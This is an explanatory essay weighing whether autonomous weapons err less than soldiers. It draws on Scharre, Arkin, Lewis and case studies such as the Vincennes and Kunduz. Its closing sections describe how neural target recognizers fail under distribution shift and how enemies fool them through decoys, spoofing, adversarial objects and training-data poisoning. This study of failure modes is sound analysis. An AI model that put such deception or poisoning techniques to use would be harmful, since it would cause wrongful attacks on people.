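# Are autonomous weapons more reliable than humans, or prone to catastrophic failure?

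## Two intuitions about machines that fire on their own

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets that no person has individually chosen. Its sensors search for whatever fits a description that people wrote beforehand, such as the signal of a certain type of radar, and it attacks what it finds. A drone whose pilot picks every target by remote control is not an autonomous weapon. The Turkish news outlet Anews explained in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. Defenders and critics of these weapons disagree about law and morality, and also about whether the machine would make more mistakes, or worse ones, than the people whose job it takes over.

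Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for the American think tank Center for a New American Security, traced this second disagreement to two intuitions that people pick up partly from science fiction and partly from their phones, computers and cars.

One intuition is that automation is reliable and adds precision. Autopilots made air travel safer, and there is no obvious reason why only aircraft should benefit. Scharre's other example is driving, which people do badly. When he wrote, car accidents killed more than 30,000 people a year in the United States, and even cars that could drive themselves only in most conditions could save many of those lives. On this view, weapons are also dangerous machines that automation could make safer, because the people who now operate them get tired and their hands shake.

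The opposite intuition is that machines escape human control and do terrible things. Films encourage this intuition, but Scharre also finds it in everyday experience with automated telephone helplines and alarm clocks set to "p.m." instead of "a.m." The clock works exactly as set, so the sleeper misses work, whereas a person asked to wake someone at 7 p.m. would have wondered why.

Scharre argues that both intuitions have a basis in reality, and that both will prove true of many systems. If a system can do the task at all, it may well do it better than people under normal conditions, but outside the bounds of its programming it may fail badly in situations where a person would have coped. Both results occur because the machine does exactly what its programmers wrote, even in situations they did not foresee. The political scientist Michael Horowitz made nearly the same point about weapons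 in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (2016), arguing that the reliability of their programming, compared with people, is also what could make them fragile.

Engineers call the range of conditions a system was built and tested for its design envelope. They call a system brittle if it performs well inside that envelope but fails suddenly and severely outside it. Scharre acknowledged in a footnote that a future artificial general intelligence might take the wider context into account and adapt, but he expected it to bring other, possibly more serious problems.

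Scharre's report also makes the generous assumption that the weapon can perform its basic functions, within the laws of war, under most operating conditions. He calls this contestable, and thinks it was clearly true in 2016 only in limited cases, such as attacks on military vehicles or undersea targets with no civilians nearby. His warning about autonomous weapons therefore accepts much of the first intuition and concerns the risks that remain.

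### Three kinds of human control

How much a failure matters depends a good deal on what the people nearby can do about it. For Scharre, an operator has effective control over an autonomous machine if they can predict what it will do, including when it will fail, and can correct it once it goes wrong. He counts any loss of that control as a failure, so that the machine no longer behaves as its operator intends. This includes cases where nothing malfunctions, such as the alarm clock.

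Scharre distinguishes three kinds of control, and Horowitz supplies a weapon for each.

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has chosen or approved. Soldiers and engineers call this having a human "in the loop". One example is the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile used by the United States and several other countries. The pilot chooses the target, usually an aircraft too far away to see, using radar data. After launch, the missile uses its own navigation and radar to find and destroy the target.

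A supervised autonomous weapon attacks on its own while a person "on the loop" watches and can stop it. Many close-in weapon systems, which protect ships and bases against incoming missiles and aircraft, can operate this way. Normally an operator identifies each threat and fires. When too many arrive at once, the operator can turn on an automatic mode, in which the computer picks the targets and shoots, and can stop the attack with an override switch. Horowitz counted more than two dozen militaries with such systems.

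In fully autonomous operation, the human is "out of the loop" and nobody can intervene while the weapon is working. Horowitz says this "arguably" describes the Israeli Harpy, a missile that loiters in the air until it detects a certain type of radar and then destroys it. Scharre compares the Harpy with the HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars but that he classes as semi-autonomous. A person chooses the specific radar for the HARM to attack, but only the type of radar and the area for the Harpy.

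The type of human control determines how long a failure can last. A semi-autonomous system stops after each task and waits for approval. A supervised system can keep failing until its supervisor notices the problem, understands it and reacts. An unsupervised system can keep failing until it finishes its task or runs out of ammunition. This raises what Scharre calls the damage potential, the harm a failing system can do before someone corrects it or it stops.

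A machine's autonomy has little to do with its intelligence. A household thermostat is fully autonomous, in Scharre's sense, whenever the house is empty, and some autonomous weapons use no artificial intelligence. The boundaries between the categories are also somewhat blurry. Horowitz points out that if a homing munition "selects and engages" its target, then autonomous weapons have existed since the Second World War.

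Both authors wrote in 2016 that autonomous weapons generally did not yet exist, with rare exceptions such as the Harpy. Activists now say that armed drones able to strike by themselves have been used in a few conflicts, though not widely, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Anews noted that it is often unclear from public information how far a person was involved in a given attack. If analysts cannot tell whether a machine or a person chose the target, they cannot say which of them made an error, which makes it hard to count the errors of either.

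### Reliability, precision and safety

Reliability is how often a system does what its operators intend under stated conditions. Precision is how close a weapon's strikes land to the point it aims at, whether or not that was the right target. Safety, in this debate, mostly means not harming people or things the operators didn't mean to harm.

Precision, safety and reliability don't always go together. Suppose an intelligence officer writes down the wrong address for an arms depot, and a missile flies through the front window of the house at that address. The strike is precise but unsafe for the family inside. Whether it is reliable depends on whose intention counts. The missile reached the coordinates it received, as its manufacturer intended, but it didn't destroy the depot, which was the commander's goal.

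Horowitz points out that the Harpy will destroy a radar whether it stands on a military base or on top of a school. He does not think this makes the weapon unpredictable, because its algorithm is simple and the outcome is easy to foresee. But a predictable weapon can still kill children when it hits exactly the type of object its operators sent it to find.

The American military's term for both cases is "unintended engagement." A 2012 Defense Department policy on autonomy in weapons, which Scharre quotes, defines this as a use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not intend to target. The definition also includes unacceptable collateral damage, meaning harm beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The house fits the first part of the definition and the school fits the second. Fratricide, an attack on one's own or allied forces,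 is also an unintended engagement, and militaries have strong reasons of their own to fear it.

These distinctions matter when judging claims in favor of autonomous weapons. Horowitz, setting out the optimists' case, writes that the weapons would almost certainly fire more accurately than soldiers and "discriminate perfectly according to their programming". The first claim is about precision, and the second is true of any working computer. Neither gives much assurance about safety until someone shows that the programming matches what the operators want in the places where they will use the weapon.

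### What "more reliable than humans" can mean

People who agree on what counts as an error can still compare machines with humans by at least three different measures.

An exposure is any decision in which a system could make a given error, and the *error rate* is the number of errors per exposure. *Total harm* is the damage from all errors, so it also depends on how often people use the system and how bad each error is. The *worst case* is the most harm a single failure could do.

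A machine can have a lower error rate than soldiers and still do more harm if it attacks more often. Suppose soldiers on a campaign make 1,000 decisions to attack and get ten wrong, and each wrong decision kills one bystander. A machine gets only two in 1,000 wrong, a fifth of the soldiers' error rate, but it is so quick and cheap that its owners let it make 10,000 attacks. It kills 20 bystanders, twice as many as the soldiers did.

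Suppose a campaign still has 1,000 attacks, but there is also a one-in-a-hundred chance that a hidden software fault turns the weapons on the wrong people and kills 500. The expected toll is then about seven, two from ordinary errors and five from the fault. That is still below the soldiers' ten, so the weapons have a lower error rate in an ordinary campaign and do less total harm on average, but their worst case is fifty times the soldiers' toll. If the chance of the fault is one in fifty, the expected toll rises to about twelve, which is more than the soldiers'. Even then, observers would see only the lower error rate in forty-nine campaigns out of fifty.

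A fair comparison has to count the worst that people do as well as their honest mistakes, and Scharre acknowledges that soldiers commit deliberate atrocities.

Much of the argument over autonomous weapons is partly about which measure to use, not just about facts. Those who expect machines to do better than humans usually focus on the error rate and assume that total harm will fall with it. Scharre defines risk as both the probability and the consequences of failure, and he mostly emphasizes the consequences. Someone could accept both the optimists' error rate and Scharre's worst case without contradiction, but would still have to decide how many ordinary deaths must be avoided to justify one remote chance of a massacre, and whether anyone can estimate that chance.

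The two sides also compare autonomous weapons with different alternatives. Optimists tend to picture a frightened or exhausted soldier with a rifle. Scharre compares an autonomous weapon with a semi-autonomous one, in which a similar machine proposes targets and a person approves them. An autonomous weapon might easily be more reliable than the soldier but less reliable than the person and machine together.

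### Who leans which way

Researchers disagree. Ronald Arkin, whom both Scharre and Horowitz cite for the hopeful view, argues that robots could reduce civilian deaths because they do not tire and presumably feel no rage or desire for revenge. Scharre leans toward the opposite view and would keep a person in the loop wherever possible. Horowitz thinks the answer depends on the weapon. He thinks autonomous munitions would be little harder to control than today's missiles. He worries more about platforms, such as a drone that patrols for insurgents, and most about systems that would plan whole operations. He adds that it is hard to gather convincing evidence about weapons that mostly do not exist, and that many of the arguments can support either side.

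It is harder to tell which intuition militaries share. They have relied on automatic defences for decades, which suggests some trust, at least for narrow tasks. Yet the stated purpose of the 2012 American policy is to minimize the probability and consequences of failures, and Horowitz expects armed forces to avoid autonomous munitions unless these are demonstrably better than semi-autonomous ones. Reuters reported in *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* that the United States, Russia and Israel oppose binding rules. Their opposition is weak evidence about reliability, because a government may want to develop weapons without restrictions whatever it thinks of their error rates.

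The International Committee of the Red Cross has warned that the effects of autonomous weapons are difficult to predict and limit, and it wants a ban on unpredictable ones and on any that directly target people. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants a similar ban on weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, with restrictions on the rest. Only part of each position is about reliability, because someone who objects to a machine killing people at all would object just as much to one that never missed.

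Governments took up these demands in Geneva at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On 21 November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons, after Russia had refused the word "negotiate", according to Magnus Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). They left open whether the instrument should become a binding protocol, and a group of government experts is to make a recommendation, according to Anews.

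## The case that machines would make fewer mistakes than people

Optimists about autonomous weapons argue that soldiers often attack the wrong people, for reasons researchers understand fairly well, such as fear, anger and a tendency to see what they expect to see. On this view, machines don't have these weaknesses, so a machine that can do a soldier's job at all should kill fewer people by mistake.

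Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, makes the best-known version of this argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He thinks soldiers' compliance with the laws of war could be much better, and he claims that robots could obey those laws better than soldiers do, though he does not expect them to behave perfectly.

He gives six reasons. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure what it is looking at. It can carry sensors that people lack, such as radar that sees through walls. Its designers can leave out fear and anger. It need not ignore evidence that contradicts a first impression. It can combine information from many sources faster than a person can. Finally, a robot working alongside soldiers could report any crimes it observed, and its presence alone might make them behave better. (This last benefit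 doesn't require the robot to fire at anyone.)

All six describe what engineers could build. The evidence in Arkin's paper is almost entirely about the failings of people.

Larry Lewis, an analyst at CNA, a nonprofit American research organization, drew on the battlefield record to argue in his 2018 report *Redefining Human Control* that having a person make the final decision to fire protects civilians less well than diplomats in Geneva tend to assume. At a 2017 meeting there, one observer worried that an autonomous weapon would not notice that an apparent fighter was mentally ill. Lewis pointed out that American soldiers in Afghanistan had several times killed people who seemed to pose a threat, and learned only afterwards that the victims were mentally ill or impaired.

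### Why soldiers attack the wrong people

Lewis found that about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan came from misidentification. In these cases, troops aimed at civilians they had mistaken for fighters, rather than hitting civilians who were near a real target.

Self-protection explains some of these errors. On 15 May 2011, American soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province saw four people digging and moving rocks on the next ridge. Enemies had attacked the post every day for a week. The soldiers took the four for men because none wore a headscarf, and one seemed to have a weapon slung over the back. The commander approved an attack in self-defense. It killed a girl and wounded four other people, all between 6 and 17 years old. They had been cutting grass for their animals with metal sickles and carrying it in their headscarves.

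A robot guarding a post could wait before firing. *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a United States working paper for the Geneva talks, similarly argues that troops under fire have little time to check whom they are shooting at. Robots that scout ahead keep soldiers out of ambushes, and automatic guns that shoot down incoming mortar rounds give them longer to decide how to respond.

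But people in no danger make the same mistake, so fear for one's own life can't be the whole explanation. On 21 February 2010, an American special forces team in Uruzgan province received intelligence that an attack was coming. The crew of a Predator drone, controlling it remotely, watched two SUVs and later a pickup truck for about three and a half hours. The vehicles changed direction several times, stopped so that the passengers could pray, and ended up about 12 kilometers from the team. Analysts studying the drone's video told its crew that children were present. The team on the ground never learned this, and the crew's descriptions to the team sounded more threatening overall than the analysts' had. Helicopters then fired on the vehicles, causing 23 civilian casualties.

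The drone's crew may have been afraid for the soldiers on the ground. If so, a robot's lack of a survival instinct would not help much, since its programmers would presumably design it to protect those soldiers too.

Expectation seems to explain more. Everyone in Uruzgan was expecting an attack, and so were the soldiers in Kunar. Psychologists call one form of this error "scenario fulfillment," in which people under stress distort or neglect whatever doesn't fit the story they already believe. Arkin gives the USS Vincennes as an example.

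### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. As it approached, crew members told the captain that it was descending toward the ship.

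In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger jet, after crew members reported that it was descending toward the ship. The plane was actually climbing, and the ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft by radar, had recorded the climb correctly. The US Navy's inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed, and blamed the false reports on stress and on an unconscious effort to make the data fit the attack the crew expected.

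The downing of Flight 655 is probably the optimists' best single case, because the Aegis system measured the aircraft's altitude correctly and people misread the data. But an autonomous Aegis might still have fired. The system had not worked out that the aircraft was an airliner, and the plane was flying toward a warship in the middle of a battle while its pilots did not answer the ship's radio warnings. A system programmed to attack only descending aircraft would have spared the 290 people on board, but one programmed to attack anything that came too close and ignored warnings would have killed them, even with no human stress involved.

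The crew had to work out from changing numbers whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. A better display would have been a simpler remedy, and it might have prevented the disaster while leaving the decision with the captain.

People can also fail by not shooting. *Trust in the Machine*, a 2019 Naval War College paper by US Navy commander Christi Montgomery, opens with an invented story in which supersonic missiles hit an American destroyer. The ship's Aegis system could have responded in time, but its officers had set it to wait for permission. Montgomery expects human judgment to fail unusually often when there is little time to react and nobody is sure whether they are at war. The Vincennes case also involved Aegis, but it calls for the opposite correction. A system that is quicker to fire will save more destroyers but shoot down more airliners, unless it is also better at telling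 missiles from airliners.

### Kunduz, Kabul and Minab

Later disasters involved better sensors and more time, but much the same errors.

On 3 October 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew were looking for a different building, about 400 meters away, which they believed the Taliban held. The US military's investigation found human errors, made worse by equipment and procedural failures. The crew had taken off hurriedly, without a full briefing. When they entered the target's coordinates, the aircraft's sensors pointed at an empty field, because the plane had moved away from its planned position. So they searched for a building that matched the description they had heard, and chose the hospital. The sensors pointed at the correct building after the plane returned to its original orbit,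 but by then the crew had already decided that the hospital was their target.

A weapon that simply flew to the coordinates might not have hit the hospital, but the crew ignored the machine partly because it had just been wrong.

The American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 is a harder case for the optimists. Days after a suicide bombing at the city's airport, drone operators followed a white Toyota for hours because they believed its driver was preparing another attack. The driver was an aid worker, and the strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The US Air Force's inspector general found no violation of the law of war, and blamed errors in execution, confirmation bias and poor communication. Arkin thinks robots could avoid roughly this kind of bias. But the operators had also started from a description of suspicious behavior that an innocent man happened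 to fit, and he would have fit it just as well if programmers had given it to a machine.

The most recent case is the 2026 bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, which killed nearly 200 children and teachers. Anna Hehir, who campaigns for binding rules on autonomous weapons, writes in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (2026) that the blame has fallen primarily on human error. She sees the bombing as a warning about acting quickly on faulty intelligence, though an optimist about autonomous weapons could count it as another human failure. Her warning seems right, because nothing obvious would have stopped an autonomous weapon that relied on the same intelligence from hitting the school.

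### Anger and exhaustion

Arkin's main evidence about anger is a 2006 survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq, run by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About 10 percent said they had mistreated noncombatants by damaging property unnecessarily or by hitting or kicking someone. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so as those with low levels. Seventeen percent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect.

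These figures are disturbing, but the survey asked about property damage, blows and attitudes, so it doesn't give the rate of wrongful killing, which the argument depends on. Respondents may have hidden their own misconduct, which would make the true figures higher. The angriest troops may also have seen the worst fighting, so it is unclear how much of the mistreatment would stop if anger alone were removed.

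Arkin also cites a study of Vietnam veterans that counted those who had seen atrocities, or had committed or abetted the murder of noncombatants. They included all the men who had been in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8 percent of those in light combat. Arkin calls the numbers staggering, but they combine witnesses with killers, and many men can witness the same massacre.

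There is even less evidence on exhaustion. Arkin cites a study from the Second World War in which 98 percent of surviving troops suffered some psychiatric trauma after 60 days of continuous combat. Such men plausibly shoot at the wrong people more often, but he doesn't say how much more often.

### How often soldiers hit their own side

Armies usually know who their own dead are, so deaths from friendly fire should be easier to count than civilian deaths. Lewis reports that friendly fire caused 19 of 109 American casualties, or 17 percent, in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Pentagon attributed 35 of 148 combat deaths, or 24 percent, to friendly fire in the 1991 Gulf War.

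Both figures give fratricide as a share of a side's own losses, which depends on how well the enemy fights, so neither is an error rate. If there had been 180 other American casualties in 2003 instead of 90, the share would have fallen to about 10 percent even if soldiers had been no more careful. Calculating an error rate would require a count of the times soldiers decided whether to shoot, and no such count seems to exist.

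The numbers are also small enough for a single incident to change them substantially. On 23 March 2003, at Nasiriyah, American A-10 pilots heard from the ground that there were no friendly forces north of a certain bridge, but a company of marines was there. The pilots attacked at least eight times and killed at least ten marines. If the 19 casualties include these men, this attack accounts for more than half of them. Not every case was purely human error, either, since a largely automatic Patriot missile battery shot down an American jet during the same invasion.

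Five days later, near Basra, two A-10 pilots saw something orange on a convoy. They knew it might be a panel marking friendly vehicles, and asked their controller, who said there were no friendly forces nearby. The pilots decided the orange objects were rockets and attacked, killing a British soldier. A machine that recognized the panels could have prevented this, but one that relied on the controller's report would have fired too. The pilots at Nasiriyah and Basra mostly lacked correct information, and an autonomous weapon would have needed it just as much.

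American forces later reduced fratricide with better identification equipment, training and procedures. Lewis considers fratricide an easier problem than civilian casualties, partly because friendly units, unlike civilians, can share their positions with one another.

### What guided munitions changed

Militaries have already automated the aiming of many weapons, so guided bombs and missiles offer a partial test of the optimists' argument. In the Vietnam War, American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties over seven years against the Thanh Hoa bridge, a supply route in North Vietnam, before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. As the United States argues, an accurate weapon lets a commander drop fewer bombs and use smaller warheads, which can reduce the danger to people who live near the target. One missile under development in 2018 was supposed to deliver a 10-pound warhead to within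 a meter of its target.

But better aim does not help an attacker choose the right target. It helps civilians near a real target, but civilians mistaken for a target are, if anything, worse off, because the bomb is less likely to miss them. This makes Lewis's finding about misidentification especially important. He also reports that drones in Afghanistan, despite their precise weapons and good cameras, caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of manned aircraft, which he blames on how forces used them.

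Hitting the intended target can still be a mistake. A coalition airstrike destroyed a bridge in Raqqa, Syria, reportedly without killing any civilians. The bridge carried the city's main water pipe, and an estimated 200,000 people lost their supply of safe water.

The working paper treats automatic target selection as a further step in the same direction as guidance, but most of its examples are weapons that guide themselves to something a person has already picked. One that comes closer to an autonomous weapon is the CBU-105, a bomb that releases smaller munitions, which find and attack individual tanks and armored vehicles. The paper praises it for being safer than cluster bombs that scatter unguided munitions. It surely is, but that doesn't show whether it is safer than a person who chooses each tank.

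### Real soldiers and ideal machines

A general weakness of this argument is that its proponents compare real soldiers, as described in investigations and surveys, with machines that engineers might one day build. Real soldiers look bad in that comparison, but they would also look bad compared with ideal soldiers.

Arkin acknowledges unsolved problems, including how to turn the laws of war into something a machine can use and how to tell combatants from noncombatants. In a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he described his laboratory's work as "baby-steps" that it had tested in simulation. He still believed that robots could outperform soldiers, "but not soon and not easily", and he supported a moratorium on deployment until the technology met international standards.

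A machine without human weaknesses may have others. It would not make the errors that fear causes, but it may make errors that people rarely make, such as failing to recognize a stretcher because it looks different from above. Showing that machines would do less wrongful harm requires counting both kinds of error.

Much of the record of soldiers' errors, including the worst ones, comes from counterinsurgency, where fighters wear no uniforms and live among civilians. Neither Arkin nor Lewis would send machines there first. Arkin says his robots are not meant for these wars in the near future, and expects them to prove useful in narrow situations in wars between states. Lewis wants militaries to start with easier settings, such as undersea warfare and air defense, where civilians are few or easy to identify.

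Critics also make an unfair comparison. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to Arkin, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that machines would struggle with perception and with using context to judge who is a legitimate target. According to Lewis (2018), in *AI and Autonomy in War*, Sparrow thinks machines should have to tell combatants from civilians perfectly, because we can expect human soldiers not to target civilians. Lewis answers that soldiers in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and Yemen have not met this standard. He prefers a test from the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, under which a machine is acceptable if it poses less risk to civilians than a human soldier would.

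Simpson and Müller's test seems more reasonable, and militaries could apply it by comparing how often autonomous and other weapons cause unintended engagements in similar operations. Lewis thinks states might be obliged to use autonomous weapons if they do well, since the law of war requires feasible precautions to protect civilians. But militaries can only make this comparison once an army has used autonomous weapons.

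A fair comparison must also allow for changes in human error rates. In May 2009, an incident at Bala Balouk in Afghanistan killed at least 26 civilians by American estimates. General Stanley McChrystal, the coalition's new commander, then changed how his forces planned operations. They placed snipers in advance so that troops would need less artillery and bombing, and they studied normal daily life in an area so that they would not mistake it for hostile activity. Civilian casualties caused by the coalition fell over time without machines taking over the decision to fire, and with no apparent increase in the coalition's own losses. Lewis attributes the fall to soldiers having fewer decisions to make in the heat of the moment. He is not a disinterested judge, as he co-wrote a study of civilian casualties for McChrystal and other commanders, according to Just Security's profile *Larry Lewis*.

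Machines could also reduce human error without firing weapons themselves. Lewis suggests that AI could warn soldiers that they may be looking at civilians, or alert them when people enter an area after planners have estimated the likely harm. *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020), an American statement to the Geneva talks, repeats five humanitarian benefits that American diplomats attribute to the technology: munitions that disarm themselves, better awareness of civilians, better predictions of an attack's effects, automated targeting, and less need for immediate fire in self-defense. Only automated targeting necessarily involves a machine in choosing what to attack, and even there the machine can be limited to proposing targets for a person to approve. Optimists therefore need to show that an autonomous weapon would do better than a well-trained soldier who has the same sensors and software.

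### Refusing a bad order

Emotions also prevent some killings. Horowitz gives the example of a soldier who spares an enemy because the man is putting down his weapon or looks about to surrender, where a robot would follow its order and kill him. The Uruzgan attack ended in a similar way, when the helicopter pilots saw people in brightly colored clothes running from the vehicles and realized that they might be women. The pilots stopped firing, although nobody had ordered them to look for such signs.

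Some of Arkin's evidence could also support the case against him. He cites interviews with American troops from the Second World War, according to which only 15 percent had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80 percent had the chance. Historians have since questioned how S.L.A. Marshall, who published the figure, arrived at it. But if it is even roughly right, many soldiers are reluctant to kill, and an army of robots would lack this restraint.

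The worry becomes more serious when the order itself is criminal. Arkin lists the motives that lead people to kill civilians in war, including genocide, revenge, plunder and the belief that terror will bring victory. He says such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence. That may be so, but leaders who think this way need only people or machines that will carry out their plans, and a robot can follow a list of targets without sharing their motives.

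Arkin proposes building robots that refuse unlawful orders, though he concedes that militaries may be reluctant to allow this. By contrast, the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) states that the key issue is to ensure that machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. This is a sensible way to prevent unintended engagements, but it offers no protection when the commander intends a massacre. Engineers can program zones where a gun will not fire, regardless of the stress of combat, but whoever controls the software can delete them.

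Optimists can fairly reply that human conscience is not very dependable either. In the 2006 survey, 45 percent of soldiers and 60 percent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. A robot that recorded everything might deter more crimes than conscience does, at least in an army whose commanders wanted to review the recordings. How much losing human restraint matters therefore depends on who owns the weapons. Most of the optimists' evidence comes from American forces, whose commanders were trying to reduce civilian deaths, according to Lewis.

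## The case that machines fail badly in unforeseen conditions

When soldiers attack the wrong people, other soldiers can usually understand how it happened. Pessimists about autonomous weapons worry more about errors that a soldier would be unlikely to make and that may occur with no outward sign that anything has changed.

Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* (2015) describes hypothetical self-driving cars that cut road deaths by 90 percent, although a human driver could easily have prevented the remaining deaths. Judged by the number of deaths alone, the cars are the better choice. The same trade-off looks less safe with weapons, because war is less predictable than road traffic and keeps producing situations that no engineer planned for, so nobody can promise that the remainder will stay at 10 percent.

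### Rules that no longer fit

How a machine becomes brittle depends on where its instructions come from. In a rule-based system, programmers can write rules only for situations they have thought of, and the program cannot check whether a rule still makes sense.

Scharre describes eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all shut down when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. The programmers presumably knew that the date line existed, but testing had not revealed what the software would do there. Conditions outside the design envelope need not look difficult to a person. A pilot looking out of the window would have noticed nothing at the date line, which is only a convention for assigning dates.

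A weapon that keeps operating can be worse than one that shuts down, because a shutdown is easy to notice and usually stops the firing. In 2023 a Russian jet flew very close to an American MQ-9 drone, dumped fuel on it and damaged its propeller, and the Air Force lost the drone. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University and former Navy aviator, points out in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025) that the drone had no rules for protecting itself, and that time delays kept its remote operators from stepping in. She writes that a drone able to reason would have changed its course, altitude or speed, as a pilot on board presumably would have done.

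Rule-based systems have the advantage that when one fails, engineers can usually find and correct the faulty instruction, so the same fault should not recur. But each correction covers only a situation that someone has already encountered.

### How a target recognizer gets a label wrong

No one can write rules that identify a missile launcher from every angle and in every light, so engineers let a program derive its own rules from examples. They might, for example, want it to tell missile launchers, fuel trucks and buses apart in aerial photographs.

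They begin by collecting thousands of photographs, mostly taken at a slant from drones, and people label the vehicle in each one. The program is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers. It uses the brightness of every pixel to calculate a score for each of the three labels. At first the scores are worthless. After each photograph, training software adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the right label's score and lower the others. After many rounds, the network labels nearly all the photographs correctly.

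No one ever gives the network a definition of a launcher. Training strengthens any pattern of pixels that tends to go with the label. If the launchers in the photographs usually cast a long shadow to one side, the network may learn to rely on the shadow. Engineers then test the network on photographs they kept out of training. But these came from the same drones, so the shadow still goes with the label, and the network does well on the test.

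Engineers commonly turn the scores into percentages by having the program raise the number *e*, about 2.72, to the power of each score and divide each result by the sum of the results. If the scores are 5 for launcher, 2 for fuel truck and 1 for bus, launcher gets about 94 percent. Engineers call this percentage the network's confidence.

Now an army uses the program with a camera that looks straight down. Below it is a farm truck carrying a long drainage pipe. From above, the dark pipe resembles the shadow, so the scores are again 5, 2 and 1, and the network labels the truck a launcher with 94 percent confidence. "Farm truck" was not one of the possible labels. The formula compares the three scores only with one another, so the percentages add up to 100 even when none of the labels is correct.

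Engineers call the difference between the training data and the data a program receives in use *distribution shift*. On the slanted photographs, about 94 in 100 labels given with 94 percent confidence may have been right, but that accuracy is not guaranteed on photographs taken from overhead.

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Patrick Tucker, 2021) reports remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer, about an experimental US Air Force program. The program did well with data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data, while its own confidence was 90 percent.

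An official gave these rough figures in a talk. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so we can't tell from his account which change caused the errors. He also did not say how often the program overlooked missiles and how often it labeled harmless objects as missiles. The difference matters a great deal in a weapon, because overlooking a missile wastes an opportunity, while a false label can get someone killed.

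Simpson worried more about the false confidence than the low accuracy, and he was probably right. If a weapon attacked only when its confidence was at least 90 percent, its commander would expect no more than about ten wrong attacks in a hundred. But if only a quarter of its labels were correct, 75 of those hundred attacks would be wrong.

Arkin argues that a robot can hold its fire when it is unsure. That helps only if the robot's confidence drops when it is likely to be wrong, and its confidence can stay high when conditions differ from those in its training data.

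Researchers have known about this kind of overconfidence for more than a decade. Scharre describes a 2015 study by Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune, who showed neural networks images that looked to people like static or wavy lines. The networks, which generally identified ordinary objects about as well as people do, labeled the images as animals or other objects with more than 99.6 percent confidence. The researchers had designed the images to cause this error, so the study doesn't show how often it would happen by chance. Scharre was bothered by how alien the mistakes were. An officer can guess that a tired sentry will misjudge shapes at dusk, but would have no reason to expect a program to label wavy lines as an animal.

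Cummings gave a more everyday example in an essay for Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues' *Policy Roundtable*, from about 2020. When a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire truck appeared in unusual poses in a 3D simulator, a vision program variously labeled them a punching bag, a parachute and a bobsled. Overturned vehicles, though rare on highways, are common on battlefields.

Companies that build driverless cars can reduce the problem by collecting more pictures. Militaries find this harder, because Chinese or Russian missiles are more difficult to photograph from every side than pedestrians and streetlights. They may have plenty of overhead images of a missile but very few from other angles.

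### An enemy who looks for the gap

Bad weather can also push a weapon outside the conditions it was designed for, but only by chance, whereas an enemy will look for whatever the weapon handles badly and do more of it.

An error rate measured in testing may not hold against an enemy who learns what causes the errors. Suppose a recognizer fails on one in every thousand views of a tank. If views come up at random, the weapon will miss about one tank in a thousand, and a test on a large random sample of photographs will measure that rate correctly. But once the enemy learns which view causes the failure, tank crews can try to present it every time, and the failure rate may approach 100 percent even though the weapon hasn't changed.

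Camouflage lowers the score of a real target, and a decoy raises the score of a worthless or protected object. An enemy can also send false data to a weapon's sensors (spoofing) or exploit the weapon's predictable behavior, which Scharre calls behavioral hacking. Because an enemy can predict what the Harpy will do as well as its owner can, an enemy who wanted to make the owner kill children would only need to put the right type of radar on a school.

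Machines can also be fooled in much stranger ways than with a wooden tank. Horowitz and colleagues describe how MIT researchers altered a model of a turtle so that a vision program reliably labeled it as a rifle. They also warn of data poisoning, in which an enemy slips bad examples into the training data so the weapon is flawed from the start. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded work on programs that are harder to deceive.

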